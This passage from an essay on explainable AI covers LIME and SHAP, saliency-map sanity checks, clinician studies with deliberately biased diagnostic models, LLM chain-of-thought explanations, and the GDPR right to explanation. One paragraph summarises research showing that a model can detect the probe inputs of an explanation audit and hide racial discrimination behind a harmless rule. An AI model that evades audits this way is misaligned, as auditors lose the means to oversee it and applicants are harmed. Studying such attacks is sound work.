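where each bracket is 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it isn't. LIME therefore attributes 23.3 points to income and 13.3 to low debt. The sum gives this applicant 27.8 points rather than the real 30, because no sum of this form fits all four scores.

The attributions also depend on σ. If all four records count equally, income gets 20 and low debt gets 10. If σ is very small, the values approach 30 and 20, the points this applicant would lose without the good income or without the low debt. All of these are correct calculations on the same model. An applicant who receives only the two numbers cannot tell which setting the bank used.

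There are usually too many possible copies to try, so LIME takes a random sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified this sampling as a source of uncertainty in the explanations. A user who sees a single list of numbers has no reason to suspect this uncertainty.

LIME can still find real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the same subjects, the program was right only 57.3% of the time. A version trained without many of the misleading words reached 69.0% on those pages but did worse on the original test, so a developer who looked only at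 test accuracy would have picked the wrong program. Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a small study in which LIME helped most of the 27 graduate students notice that a deliberately bad wolf detector relied on snow.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on models whose workings they already knew. These models used at most ten words to judge any book or DVD review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME works on simple models, but people need it for complicated ones, where nobody knows the right answer to compare it with. They warned that if a model is highly irregular even close to the case being explained, there may be no simple sum that explains it faithfully. They suggested measuring how well the sum fits the model and showing the user the result.

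### How SHAP divides up a score

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied this rule to models, treating the input variables as the players and the output as the payoff.

The rule adds the variables one at a time, notes how much each addition changes the score, and averages the changes over every possible order. For Model A, adding good income first raises the score from 0 to 10. Adding it after low debt raises the score from 0 to 30. Income's average contribution is (10 + 30) / 2 = 20. Low debt adds 0 if it comes first and 20 if it comes after income, so its average is 10. The general formula for variable i is

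φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ].

Here M is the number of variables, and the sum runs over every set S of variables other than i. v(S) is the score when only the variables in S are known, and |S| is the number of variables in S. The factorials give the share of all orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i. With two variables, each of the two terms gets a weight of ½, so the formula gives the average used above.

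Lundberg and Lee's main argument for the rule is a uniqueness theorem. Among explanations that give each variable one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The numbers plus a baseline add up exactly to the model's output. A missing variable gets zero. And if a bank changes its model so that income contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other variables are, income's attribution does not fall. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee these properties, as its total of 27.8 for a score of 30 shows.

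Lundberg and Lee also found weights for LIME's fourth step that make it produce Shapley values. The weights are infinite for the complete record and for the record with everything removed, so the fitted sum has to match both scores exactly. For Model A, the sum must be 30 for the complete record and 0 for the empty one, and the closest fit to the other scores then gives contributions of 20 and 10.

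The theorem is a reason to use SHAP only for people who want those properties. Attributions that add up exactly are attractive in a letter to an applicant, but none of the three properties requires the attributions to show what would happen if the applicant's income fell.

Users of SHAP also have to decide how to represent a missing variable, since most models cannot accept a blank. The calculation above treated a missing good income as a poor one. Lundberg and Lee instead average the score over the values the variable might take. Suppose half of all applicants have a good income, half have low debt, and the two are unrelated. The baseline for Model A is then the average score of 10, and the attributions are 12.5 for income and 7.5 for debt. Income gets 12.5 instead of 20 because the bank is now comparing this applicant with the average one, rather than with someone who has neither advantage.

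To simplify the averaging, many programs assume that the input variables are unrelated even when they aren't. They may then have the model score a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment. The number of combinations also doubles with each added variable and passes a billion at thirty variables. For models in general, SHAP therefore relies on sampling too, though faster methods exist for some kinds of model.

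### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose a second bank uses Model B, which scores the same two facts differently.

| Applicant has | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Good income only | 10 | 20 |
| Low debt only | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 30 |

In Model B, good income adds 20 points and low debt adds 10, whichever comes first. With "neither" as the baseline, an applicant who has both gets the same SHAP explanation from the two banks: 20 points for income and 10 for low debt.

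The SHAP values are correct for both models, but they do not show how the score would change if the applicant's debt or income changed, which the applicant may need to know. If both banks lend to anyone with at least 15 points, both approve this person. If the person's debt then rises, the score under Model A drops to 10, and the bank refuses the next loan. Under Model B it drops only to 20, and the bank still approves. If the person loses the good income instead, the score drops to 0 under Model A and 10 under Model B, so both banks refuse.

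The two models differ because the facts interact in Model A. Low debt adds 20 points for a person with a good income and nothing for anyone else, and the SHAP attribution is the average, 10. Model B is additive, meaning its score is a sum of separate contributions, one for each variable. An applicant who knew this could safely read each attribution as the number of points they would lose without that advantage.

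The explanation tells the applicant that if the model scores 0 for neither good income nor low debt and 30 for both, it must score good income alone exactly 10 points above low debt alone. But many different models would give the same explanation. Using average customers as the baseline would separate Models A and B, but other models would still be indistinguishable. For example, a model with scores of −10, 15, 5 and 30, in the order of the table, would then get the same baseline and attributions as Model A. With ten yes-or-no variables, a model can have 1,024 different scores, which SHAP summarises in ten attributions and a baseline.

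### Earlier warnings about explanations

Researchers found problems with explanations before anyone proved general results about what explanations leave open. Much of the early evidence concerned saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a neural network's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple test of faithfulness. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so an explanation of the network should change when the weights are replaced with random numbers. The researchers randomised all the weights at once, then in successive layers, then in single layers, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels, so it could not learn the real connection between picture and label.

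*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps did not depend on the network's weights or training data. A developer could have looked at a convincing outline of a bird and learned nothing about why the network classified the image as a bird.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged the 2018 test by showing that its result depends on the pictures and the task. In experiments using pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer, the maps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network, and guided backpropagation passed the test. The 2018 result therefore shows that a map can look sensible without reflecting what the network learned, but it does not prove that the method is always useless.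 The later study also acknowledges that nobody knows what the "correct" map is for an ordinary picture.

Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same output. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 84% of data scientists said they met such conflicts in their daily work. Even on Model A, with only two variables, LIME gave 23.3 and 13.3 where SHAP gave 20 and 10. The methods average over different things, so their results can differ without either calculation containing an error. The data scientist then has to choose between them, and a company could choose the explanation it likes best.

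A company could also rig its model to mislead both methods, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. The attacks work because LIME and SHAP feed a model altered records, which often look unlike those of any real person. A lender could write a program that recognises such records and scores them with a harmless rule, while still scoring real applicants by race. The explanation would then describe the harmless rule, and an auditor who had only the explanations would have little chance of noticing.

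### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, argue that these failures all occur because an explanation of one case is too limited for an arbitrarily complex model, not because the algorithms are especially bad. They published a first version in 2025 as *Informative post-hoc explanations only exist for simple functions* and revised the definition of "informative" in the November 2026 version.

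The definition starts from what the recipient already knows. Suppose an applicant knows only that the bank's model belongs to some class, such as all decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, and its depth is the largest number of questions on any path to a score. Once the applicant learns their score, they can rule out every tree that would have given a different one, and the explanation lets them also rule out every tree that would have come with a different explanation.

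To see whether this second step taught the applicant anything useful, Günther and colleagues draw a random sample of other people and consider every list of scores that the remaining trees could give them. They call the explanation informative if, for large enough samples, it has some chance of ruling out at least one list that was possible before. An uninformative explanation may let the applicant rule out some trees, but the ones that remain can still score any such sample in every way that was possible before.

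The theorems on SHAP and on anchors depend on how deep the trees can be. An anchor is a rule such as "the model approves 95% of applicants with an income above 40,000 euros and debt below 5,000 euros". The 95% is the anchor's precision, the share of people covered by the rule who get the same decision.

| Explanation | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Uninformative | Informative |
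| Anchor with precision between 0 and 100% | Uninformative | Informative |
| Anchor with precision of exactly 100% | Informative | Informative |

The theorems assume that inputs vary continuously, that every combination of values is possible, and that the trees give scores between −1 and 1. They apply to the common version of SHAP that averages over each missing variable as if it were unrelated to the others. They also assume exact SHAP values, so computing the values more accurately would not help.

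The proof for SHAP relies on the fact that an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average and on its scores for people who match the applicant exactly on at least one variable. If incomes and debts vary continuously, a random sample will contain nobody with exactly the same income or debt as the applicant. A deep enough tree can therefore put each person in the sample into a separate tiny box and give that box any score without changing the applicant's SHAP values. A tree of depth 3 can't do this because it has at most eight different scores, and once those are set to fit people in the sample, none are left to adjust to match the SHAP values.

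SHAP remains uninformative even for additive models if each variable's contribution can be a tree of any depth. The applicant then knows exactly what their income contributed, but the contribution could be completely different for someone who earns one euro more. The negative results for SHAP still hold for any finite number of explained cases. Gradient explanations, which are closely related to LIME, report how the output responds to a tiny change in each input. They have the same weakness unless there is a limit on how fast that response can change.

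These results are strong, but they rely on a strict definition of "informative". An explanation counts as informative only if it makes some list of scores impossible, whereas a statistician would often accept one that makes it unlikely. If the anchor above has a precision of 95%, the chance that ten random applicants who satisfy it will all be refused is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Under the theorem, the anchor is uninformative because this could still happen, but the 95% is useful to a bank's customers. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments to future research.

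The assumption that inputs are continuous also matters, because many entries in a loan file are categories or yes-or-no answers that different applicants often share. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for models that are constant within each cell of a fixed grid, provided that applicants can fall in every cell. The explanation of Models A and B was informative in the same weak sense, although it did not distinguish the two models.

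They do not conclude that people should stop using LIME or SHAP. A developer looking for odd behaviour can treat an explanation as a hint and check it on the model, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with the word "Posting". A loan applicant usually cannot run that check, and would need to be told how complex the model is or how far the explanation holds.

### Explanation cards

In October 2026, several of the same researchers proposed that companies give people that information on a card attached to each explanation (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*). The card would state in ordinary language which conclusions the recipient can and cannot draw. The company can calculate how far the explanation holds because it has the model.

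In their loan example, a bank refuses a loan to an invented applicant, aged 32 with 4,000 dollars in the bank, and suggests reapplying with 14,000 dollars. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. The applicant plans to save for two years, assuming that being 34 will not matter and that having more than 14,000 dollars will do no harm. With a complex model, either assumption may be false.

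The researchers then made a real card for a decision tree trained on German credit records. Its advice to a refused applicant is to open a savings account with at least 100 marks in it. The advice holds as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Changes in housing or other loans would not affect it, but a new job or a change in the number of dependants might. Other applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings get the same refusal and the same advice. The card gives the applicant something specific to dispute, because it is hard to see why opening a checking account should put a loan at risk.

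In the medical example, a doctor uses SHAP to explain a model that predicts heart disease. For a patient aged 43, the SHAP value for age is −0.22. Most other patients of about that age have values between −0.3 and −0.1, and the values rise with age. The model would not necessarily predict a higher risk if this patient were older, though the doctor may conclude that it would. In one of the paper's examples, the SHAP values for age are higher for older patients, yet the predicted risk falls when the researchers raise one patient's age and keep everything else fixed. The likely reason is that other variables, such as chest pain during exercise, also change with age.

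To make the SHAP card, the researchers take the 50 patients most similar to the one in question and change each patient's age. They record the largest and smallest effects on the prediction, which appear on the card as two dotted lines. The doctor can read the SHAP values as approximate effects of age only if the lines are close together. For Model B, such a card would show that no longer having low debt always lowers the score by exactly 10 points. For Model A, it would show a drop of anywhere between 0 and 20 points, so the applicant would know not to rely on the SHAP value of 10.

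Günther and colleagues prove two results that support the proposal. The first is that SHAP values become informative when they are guaranteed to vary by no more than a small stated amount within a stated region. The second is that if each SHAP value depends almost entirely on its own variable within a region, the model is nearly additive there. If ε is the average variation in a SHAP value that its variable's own value leaves unexplained, the mean squared error of the additive approximation is at most d² × ε for d variables. With ten variables the bound is 100 times ε, so each SHAP value has to be very stable for the bound to be useful.

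Nobody has yet tested whether the cards reduce misunderstandings. The SHAP card is also fairly technical, and a card may show only that an explanation holds in too small a region to be useful. The applicant still has to trust the bank to calculate the guarantee correctly. A regulator with access to the model could repeat the calculation, and a false statement on a card would be easier to disprove than a vague claim that income "mattered".

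Leonelli (2026) rejects the whole approach in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*. Leonelli argues that a person who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation, not the model's reasoning, so the structure of the reasoning has to be fixed before the system makes any decisions. This criticism is fair when an explanation is given on its own. But Leonelli goes too far in saying that such explanations have no formal relationship to the model. For Model B, the SHAP values are the model's own contributions, and a card could guarantee this.

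The cards strengthen Rudin's case for interpretable models. SHAP values are easiest to read when a model is nearly additive, and a bank whose model is nearly additive for all its customers could probably replace it with an additive one that anybody can check. The cards would be most useful where a complex model is more accurate overall but behaves simply for many applicants. The bank could then give those applicants an explanation to act on and tell the others that it has no such explanation for them.

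## Whether explanations helped clinicians notice a biased model

In December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an experiment in the medical journal JAMA that tested whether an explanation helps clinicians notice that a diagnostic model is using the wrong evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees AI software in healthcare, had asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. This safeguard works only if clinicians recognise faulty explanations.

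### The experiment

The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine short accounts of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinician judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. The Hospitalist reported that the first two accounts had no AI output, to establish a baseline. The next six included a model's predictions, and the last included advice from an imaginary colleague.

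Three of the six AI cases used a standard model and three used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The trial's registration, copied in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biases, of which each clinician met only one:

- The model always rated heart failure as highly likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more.
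- The model always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over.
- The model always rated COPD as highly likely when the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap with each prediction. A heatmap is a saliency map laid over the X-ray in colour. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows two examples. On the X-ray of a patient with pneumonia, the standard model's map highlights relevant parts of the lung. The biased model's map highlights signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

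Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost with each kind of help.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Heatmaps raised it by about two points, which Healthcare Dive reported was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues had expected them to recover part of the loss. Most of the loss was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom the clinicians correctly cleared. The clinicians were therefore accepting the model's false alarms and diagnosing illnesses patients did not have.

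### Why the heatmaps did not warn them

In this experiment, the heatmaps did show that the model relied on the wrong evidence, so more faithful maps would probably not have helped. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered the explanations obvious, because the model relied entirely on areas unrelated to the disease. Inaccurate heatmaps are a known problem in general, and researchers quoted in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* concluded that saliency maps are not reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

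To benefit from the map, a clinician had to understand that the colours showed what the model relied on, notice that those areas had nothing to do with pneumonia, and conclude that the prediction was worthless. Nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models can be systematically biased, so many had no reason to look for bias. A clinician who assumes the model is competent may think a bright patch on the bones means it has found something a human would miss.

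A heatmap also marks which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction without explaining why they mattered. The heatmap of the bones did not indicate that the patient's age was a factor, let alone that the prediction would change if the patient were 79. Clinicians had to guess that from the colours. The researchers suggested that a written explanation might work better, and that clinicians may need training and experience with heatmaps. The experiment did not vary these causes separately, so it can't show which mattered most.

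Medical experience only partly protects against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Researchers use the terms overreliance and automation bias for accepting a machine's output despite evidence against it. This tends to be worse when the output is hard to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

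The Michigan experiment was an online survey, and its participants were younger than average. Nobody's health depended on the answers, so clinicians may have looked less carefully than they would when treating patients. Each also saw only three biased predictions, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. However, the faults were probably cruder than most real ones, which should have made them easier to notice.

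### When people can see the whole model

The heatmap might be at fault, and people might do better with an interpretable model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) tested this in four experiments on 3,800 lay people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. Some saw the model as a black box, while others saw its formula, which in the simplest version added $1,000 per square foot and $350,000 per bathroom to a fixed amount.

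People who saw the simple formula were better at predicting the model's output, so they understood it better by the "what if" test. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who had a black box with eight input variables, although following it more closely would have made them more accurate.

People who could see the formula also did worse on an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which is far too much for a one-bedroom home, and they corrected this mistake less than people who could not see the formula. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices scaled down to ordinary American levels.

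The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In their third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and then revised their estimates. This time, people who saw the formula corrected the mistakes as well as the others did. In the fourth experiment, some participants got a message saying the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved everyone's estimates and removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

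These results complicate Rudin's case for interpretable models but don't refute it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found their trick apartments by reading the formula and noticing how much each bathroom raised the predicted price, which would have been much harder with a black box. The visible formula helped researchers look for faults even though it hindered people pricing one apartment after another.

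### Explanations that make all advice more convincing

In earlier experiments where explanations seemed to improve people's decisions, the explanations might only have taught people to defer to the AI. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in the studies they reviewed was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would raise their scores. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with AI help 75%, and the AI alone 87%.

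They therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good: judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 people online. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. When LIME also highlighted the most influential words, accuracy was essentially the same, at 88%.

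On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in this average. Explanations written by a person did not significantly improve the final decisions either. The book reviews were an exception, as people with explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, which may have made them more suspicious of the AI.

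Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Explanations made no significant difference to either result.

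Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat both, with an average effect size of 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI alone, with an effect size of 0.54. In one set of experiments that used the same interface, people classified about 81% of bird pictures correctly, the AI about 73% and the two together about 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, an explanation can't make up for a lack of knowledge about the subject.

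Explanations have not helped on average, but they may help in some cases. There were too few experiments to show whether explanations help with some kinds of AI and not others, and their results varied greatly.

### When a language model writes out its reasoning

Most of these experiments used models that produce a label or a number, with highlights or a formula as the explanation. A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, which a doctor can compare with medical knowledge. This addresses the complaint that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model but not why. More recent experiments with chain of thought are somewhat encouraging, but they provide little evidence that it helps people catch errors.

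The most favourable result comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others got advice from GPT-4, a language model from 2023, in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more than those who got the single diagnosis.

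Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only weakly. GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% against 75%), so the radiologists who saw the reasoning also had slightly better advice. The reasoning had no significant effect in cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or equally wrong, although limiting the analysis to these cases excluded those where the reasoning had helped most. In another analysis, which adjusted for whether the advice was right, radiologists still did better with the reasoning.

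The most direct test is how radiologists responded to wrong advice. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, 30.4% of answers from the group that saw the model's reasoning matched its diagnosis, compared with 30.6% from the group that saw a single diagnosis. The reasoning seems to have made almost no difference, though the comparison is rough because each group had only four or five wrong diagnoses. Radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses did much worse. They gave the top answer 80% of the time when it was wrong and badly explained, even though doctors are trained to compare possible diagnoses in this way.

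Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice errors in the reasoning itself. They took a model's reasoning about moral situations shown in pictures and introduced one kind of error at a time. Each of 800 online participants read one of these texts and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. Participants reported an error in 69% of the texts with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the texts that had none.

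People who agreed with the model's verdict tended to trust it more and notice fewer errors. A confident tone, with words such as "clearly" and "definitely", also made people less likely to report an error, but it hardly changed how much they said they trusted the model, so asking only about trust would have missed the effect. Moral questions have no agreed answer, so people may be better at noticing errors in answers to medical or legal ones. But the participants, unlike most readers, knew to look for an error.

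The low figure for omissions matters most for faults like the one in the Michigan experiment. Suppose a language model diagnosed pneumonia because of a patient's age but wrote only about cough and fever. Nothing in the text would be false or contradictory, so the reader would have to notice that age was missing. Omissions were also the most common error that Park and colleagues found in the unaltered reasoning of six models.

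Newer work on heatmaps is consistent with the older results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, not a significant improvement. The reviewers judged only eight of the studies they included, about 16%, to be at low risk of bias.

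### How seldom researchers test explanations on people

Researchers could have found these problems earlier if they had routinely tested explanations on the people meant to use them. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms suggesting a test on people, such as "user evaluation", and 128 of these (0.7% of the total) reported one.

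The true share of papers that tested their claims on people is almost certainly higher, because the published search terms include "user test" and "human experiment" but not "user study", a common name for this kind of research. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five included a test with users. Suh and colleagues reply that even if their count were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested their claims on people.

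Many of the tests they found were also weak. Thirteen papers did not say how many people took part. Some tests only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad explanation. A test can also leave out the hardest part of the problem, which is recognizing wrong advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations helped, but the researchers used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Such a test cannot show whether explanations help people judge advice or just make them accept it.

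### Designs that helped

The designs that worked best in these experiments made people think about the case itself. Asking people for their own estimate before showing them the model and warning them that an apartment was unusual both removed the harm done by the visible formula. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) describes a wider class of such measures, called cognitive forcing, which interrupt people as they decide so that they reason instead of following a rule of thumb.

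The evidence for the warning is stronger than the evidence for deciding first, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues randomly assigned the warning within one experiment but inferred the benefit of deciding first by comparing experiments that also differed in other ways. The Michigan experiment had no group that diagnosed before seeing the prediction, so it can't show whether diagnosing first would have protected clinicians from the biased models. Diagnosing first would at least give a doctor something to compare the prediction with, but it would take time, and a doctor whose first diagnosis is wrong may then resist good advice.

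In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, a simple confidence score worked as well as explanations, and it is easier to produce. They also tried showing arguments for two answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with doubtful advice less often, but their final answers were not significantly better, perhaps because they knew to doubt the AI but didn't know the right answer. Confidence scores would not have helped in the Michigan experiment, because the biased models' confidence was always high.

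### Validation instead of explanation

Some researchers conclude that medicine should stop relying on explanations and ask for proof that a system works. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have long used treatments without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin, for example, for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, because they had good evidence of its effects. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current methods cannot reliably explain individual decisions, and that thorough validation is a more direct way to make AI safe. *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of the debate, reports a similar argument that health professionals care more about useful information from a trustworthy source than about understanding exactly how it was produced.

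Validation would easily have exposed the biased pneumonia model if somebody had tested it separately on older patients. Suppose a hospital tries it on 1,000 patients, 100 of them aged 80 or over. The model correctly classifies 85% of the younger patients and diagnoses pneumonia in all the older ones, only 40 of whom have it. It is correct for 805 patients overall, or 80.5%, which looks acceptable, but for only 40% of the older ones. *An Exploratory Study*, a 2026 paper on AI and urological images that cites the Michigan results, recommends testing on the population that will use the system, checking subgroups chosen in advance and monitoring results after release.

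It is hard to know which groups to check. A hospital would probably think of age and weight but might never compare X-rays with and without a particular filter. This difficulty is the best argument for keeping explanations during development. A developer who looks through hundreds of heatmaps and finds the model repeatedly highlighting something outside the lungs can form a suspicion, then test it on new patients. LIME exposed the word "Posting" in much the same way. The developer has time, expects faults and can experiment on the model, while a doctor with one patient has none of these advantages. Ghassemi and colleagues also accept that explanations can help find faults in a model, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears.

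Another reply, close to Floridi and colleagues' argument about autonomy, is that patients are owed reasons, however accurate the system is. Even if a validation study shows that a model is right for 85% of people like them, patients still don't know why it classified them as ill, or whether it missed something unusual about them.

Often the doctor can give those reasons without explaining the model, by pointing to the fever, the blood test and the shadow on the lung. This works if the doctor has weighed that evidence. A doctor who just followed the prediction would be making up a justification afterwards, and a heatmap would make that justification more convincing without making it true. The comparison with aspirin is weakest when a hospital uses a model's output to deny a patient treatment. If the patient contests that decision, evidence that the model is usually right does not help them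 show that it was wrong in their case.

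## The right to an explanation: an Austrian credit score before the EU's highest court

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract that would have cost her 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy. The customer, whom the court papers call CK, asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her. But the information she received showed that her credit standing was very good.

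Loomis lost his case in Wisconsin because the justices found that he could defend himself without knowing how COMPAS weighed the facts about him. CK, however, could rely on the GDPR, which lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's highest court decided in her case what those words require.

### A right that scholars disagreed about

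Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Organisations may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When relying on a contract or consent, an organisation must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to information about the logic behind these decisions. The word "explanation" appears in neither article, only in recital 71, one of the introductory passages that help courts interpret the law but do not create rights on their own.

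In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of an individual decision. On their reading, a bank could satisfy Article 15 with a general description of its system, for example that it considers income and payment history. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is only meaningful if people can use it to exercise their rights, and a refused applicant can do little with a general description. Other scholars, cited in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026), derived the right to an explanation from the right to contest a decision.

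The EU's highest court first settled a different question, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, which argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could be left without an explanation, because the agency would not owe them one and the bank would not know how the score was calculated. The court had suspended CK's case until this ruling, but the judge in Vienna then replied that the ruling did not answer her questions.

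### What the expert thought CK should receive

The Austrian data protection authority had already ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its assessment of CK. The company appealed, arguing that it did not have to disclose more because of a trade secret. In October 2019 a federal court ruled for CK, finding that the company had broken the GDPR by failing to provide meaningful information, or at least by failing to justify its refusal. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight.

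CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused on the ground that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although it had told her nothing new since the ruling. She took the city to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
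- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the exact ranges within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone in an age band gets the same points

With this list, CK could have recalculated her score by hand. The expert also wanted her to see the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the company had described its formula correctly. That would have involved other people's data, so the Vienna court asked the EU's highest court how far her right to an explanation extended.

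### What the court decided

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled the scholarly dispute by holding, in paragraph 57, that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision worked and of its result. The judges reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly contest it.

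Under paragraph 58, the organisation must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The judges therefore required what XAI researchers call faithfulness, and an account of equal weights would not be enough if the company scored CK in some other way. If the Vienna court confirms that the real assessment differed from the one she received, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference (paragraph 65).

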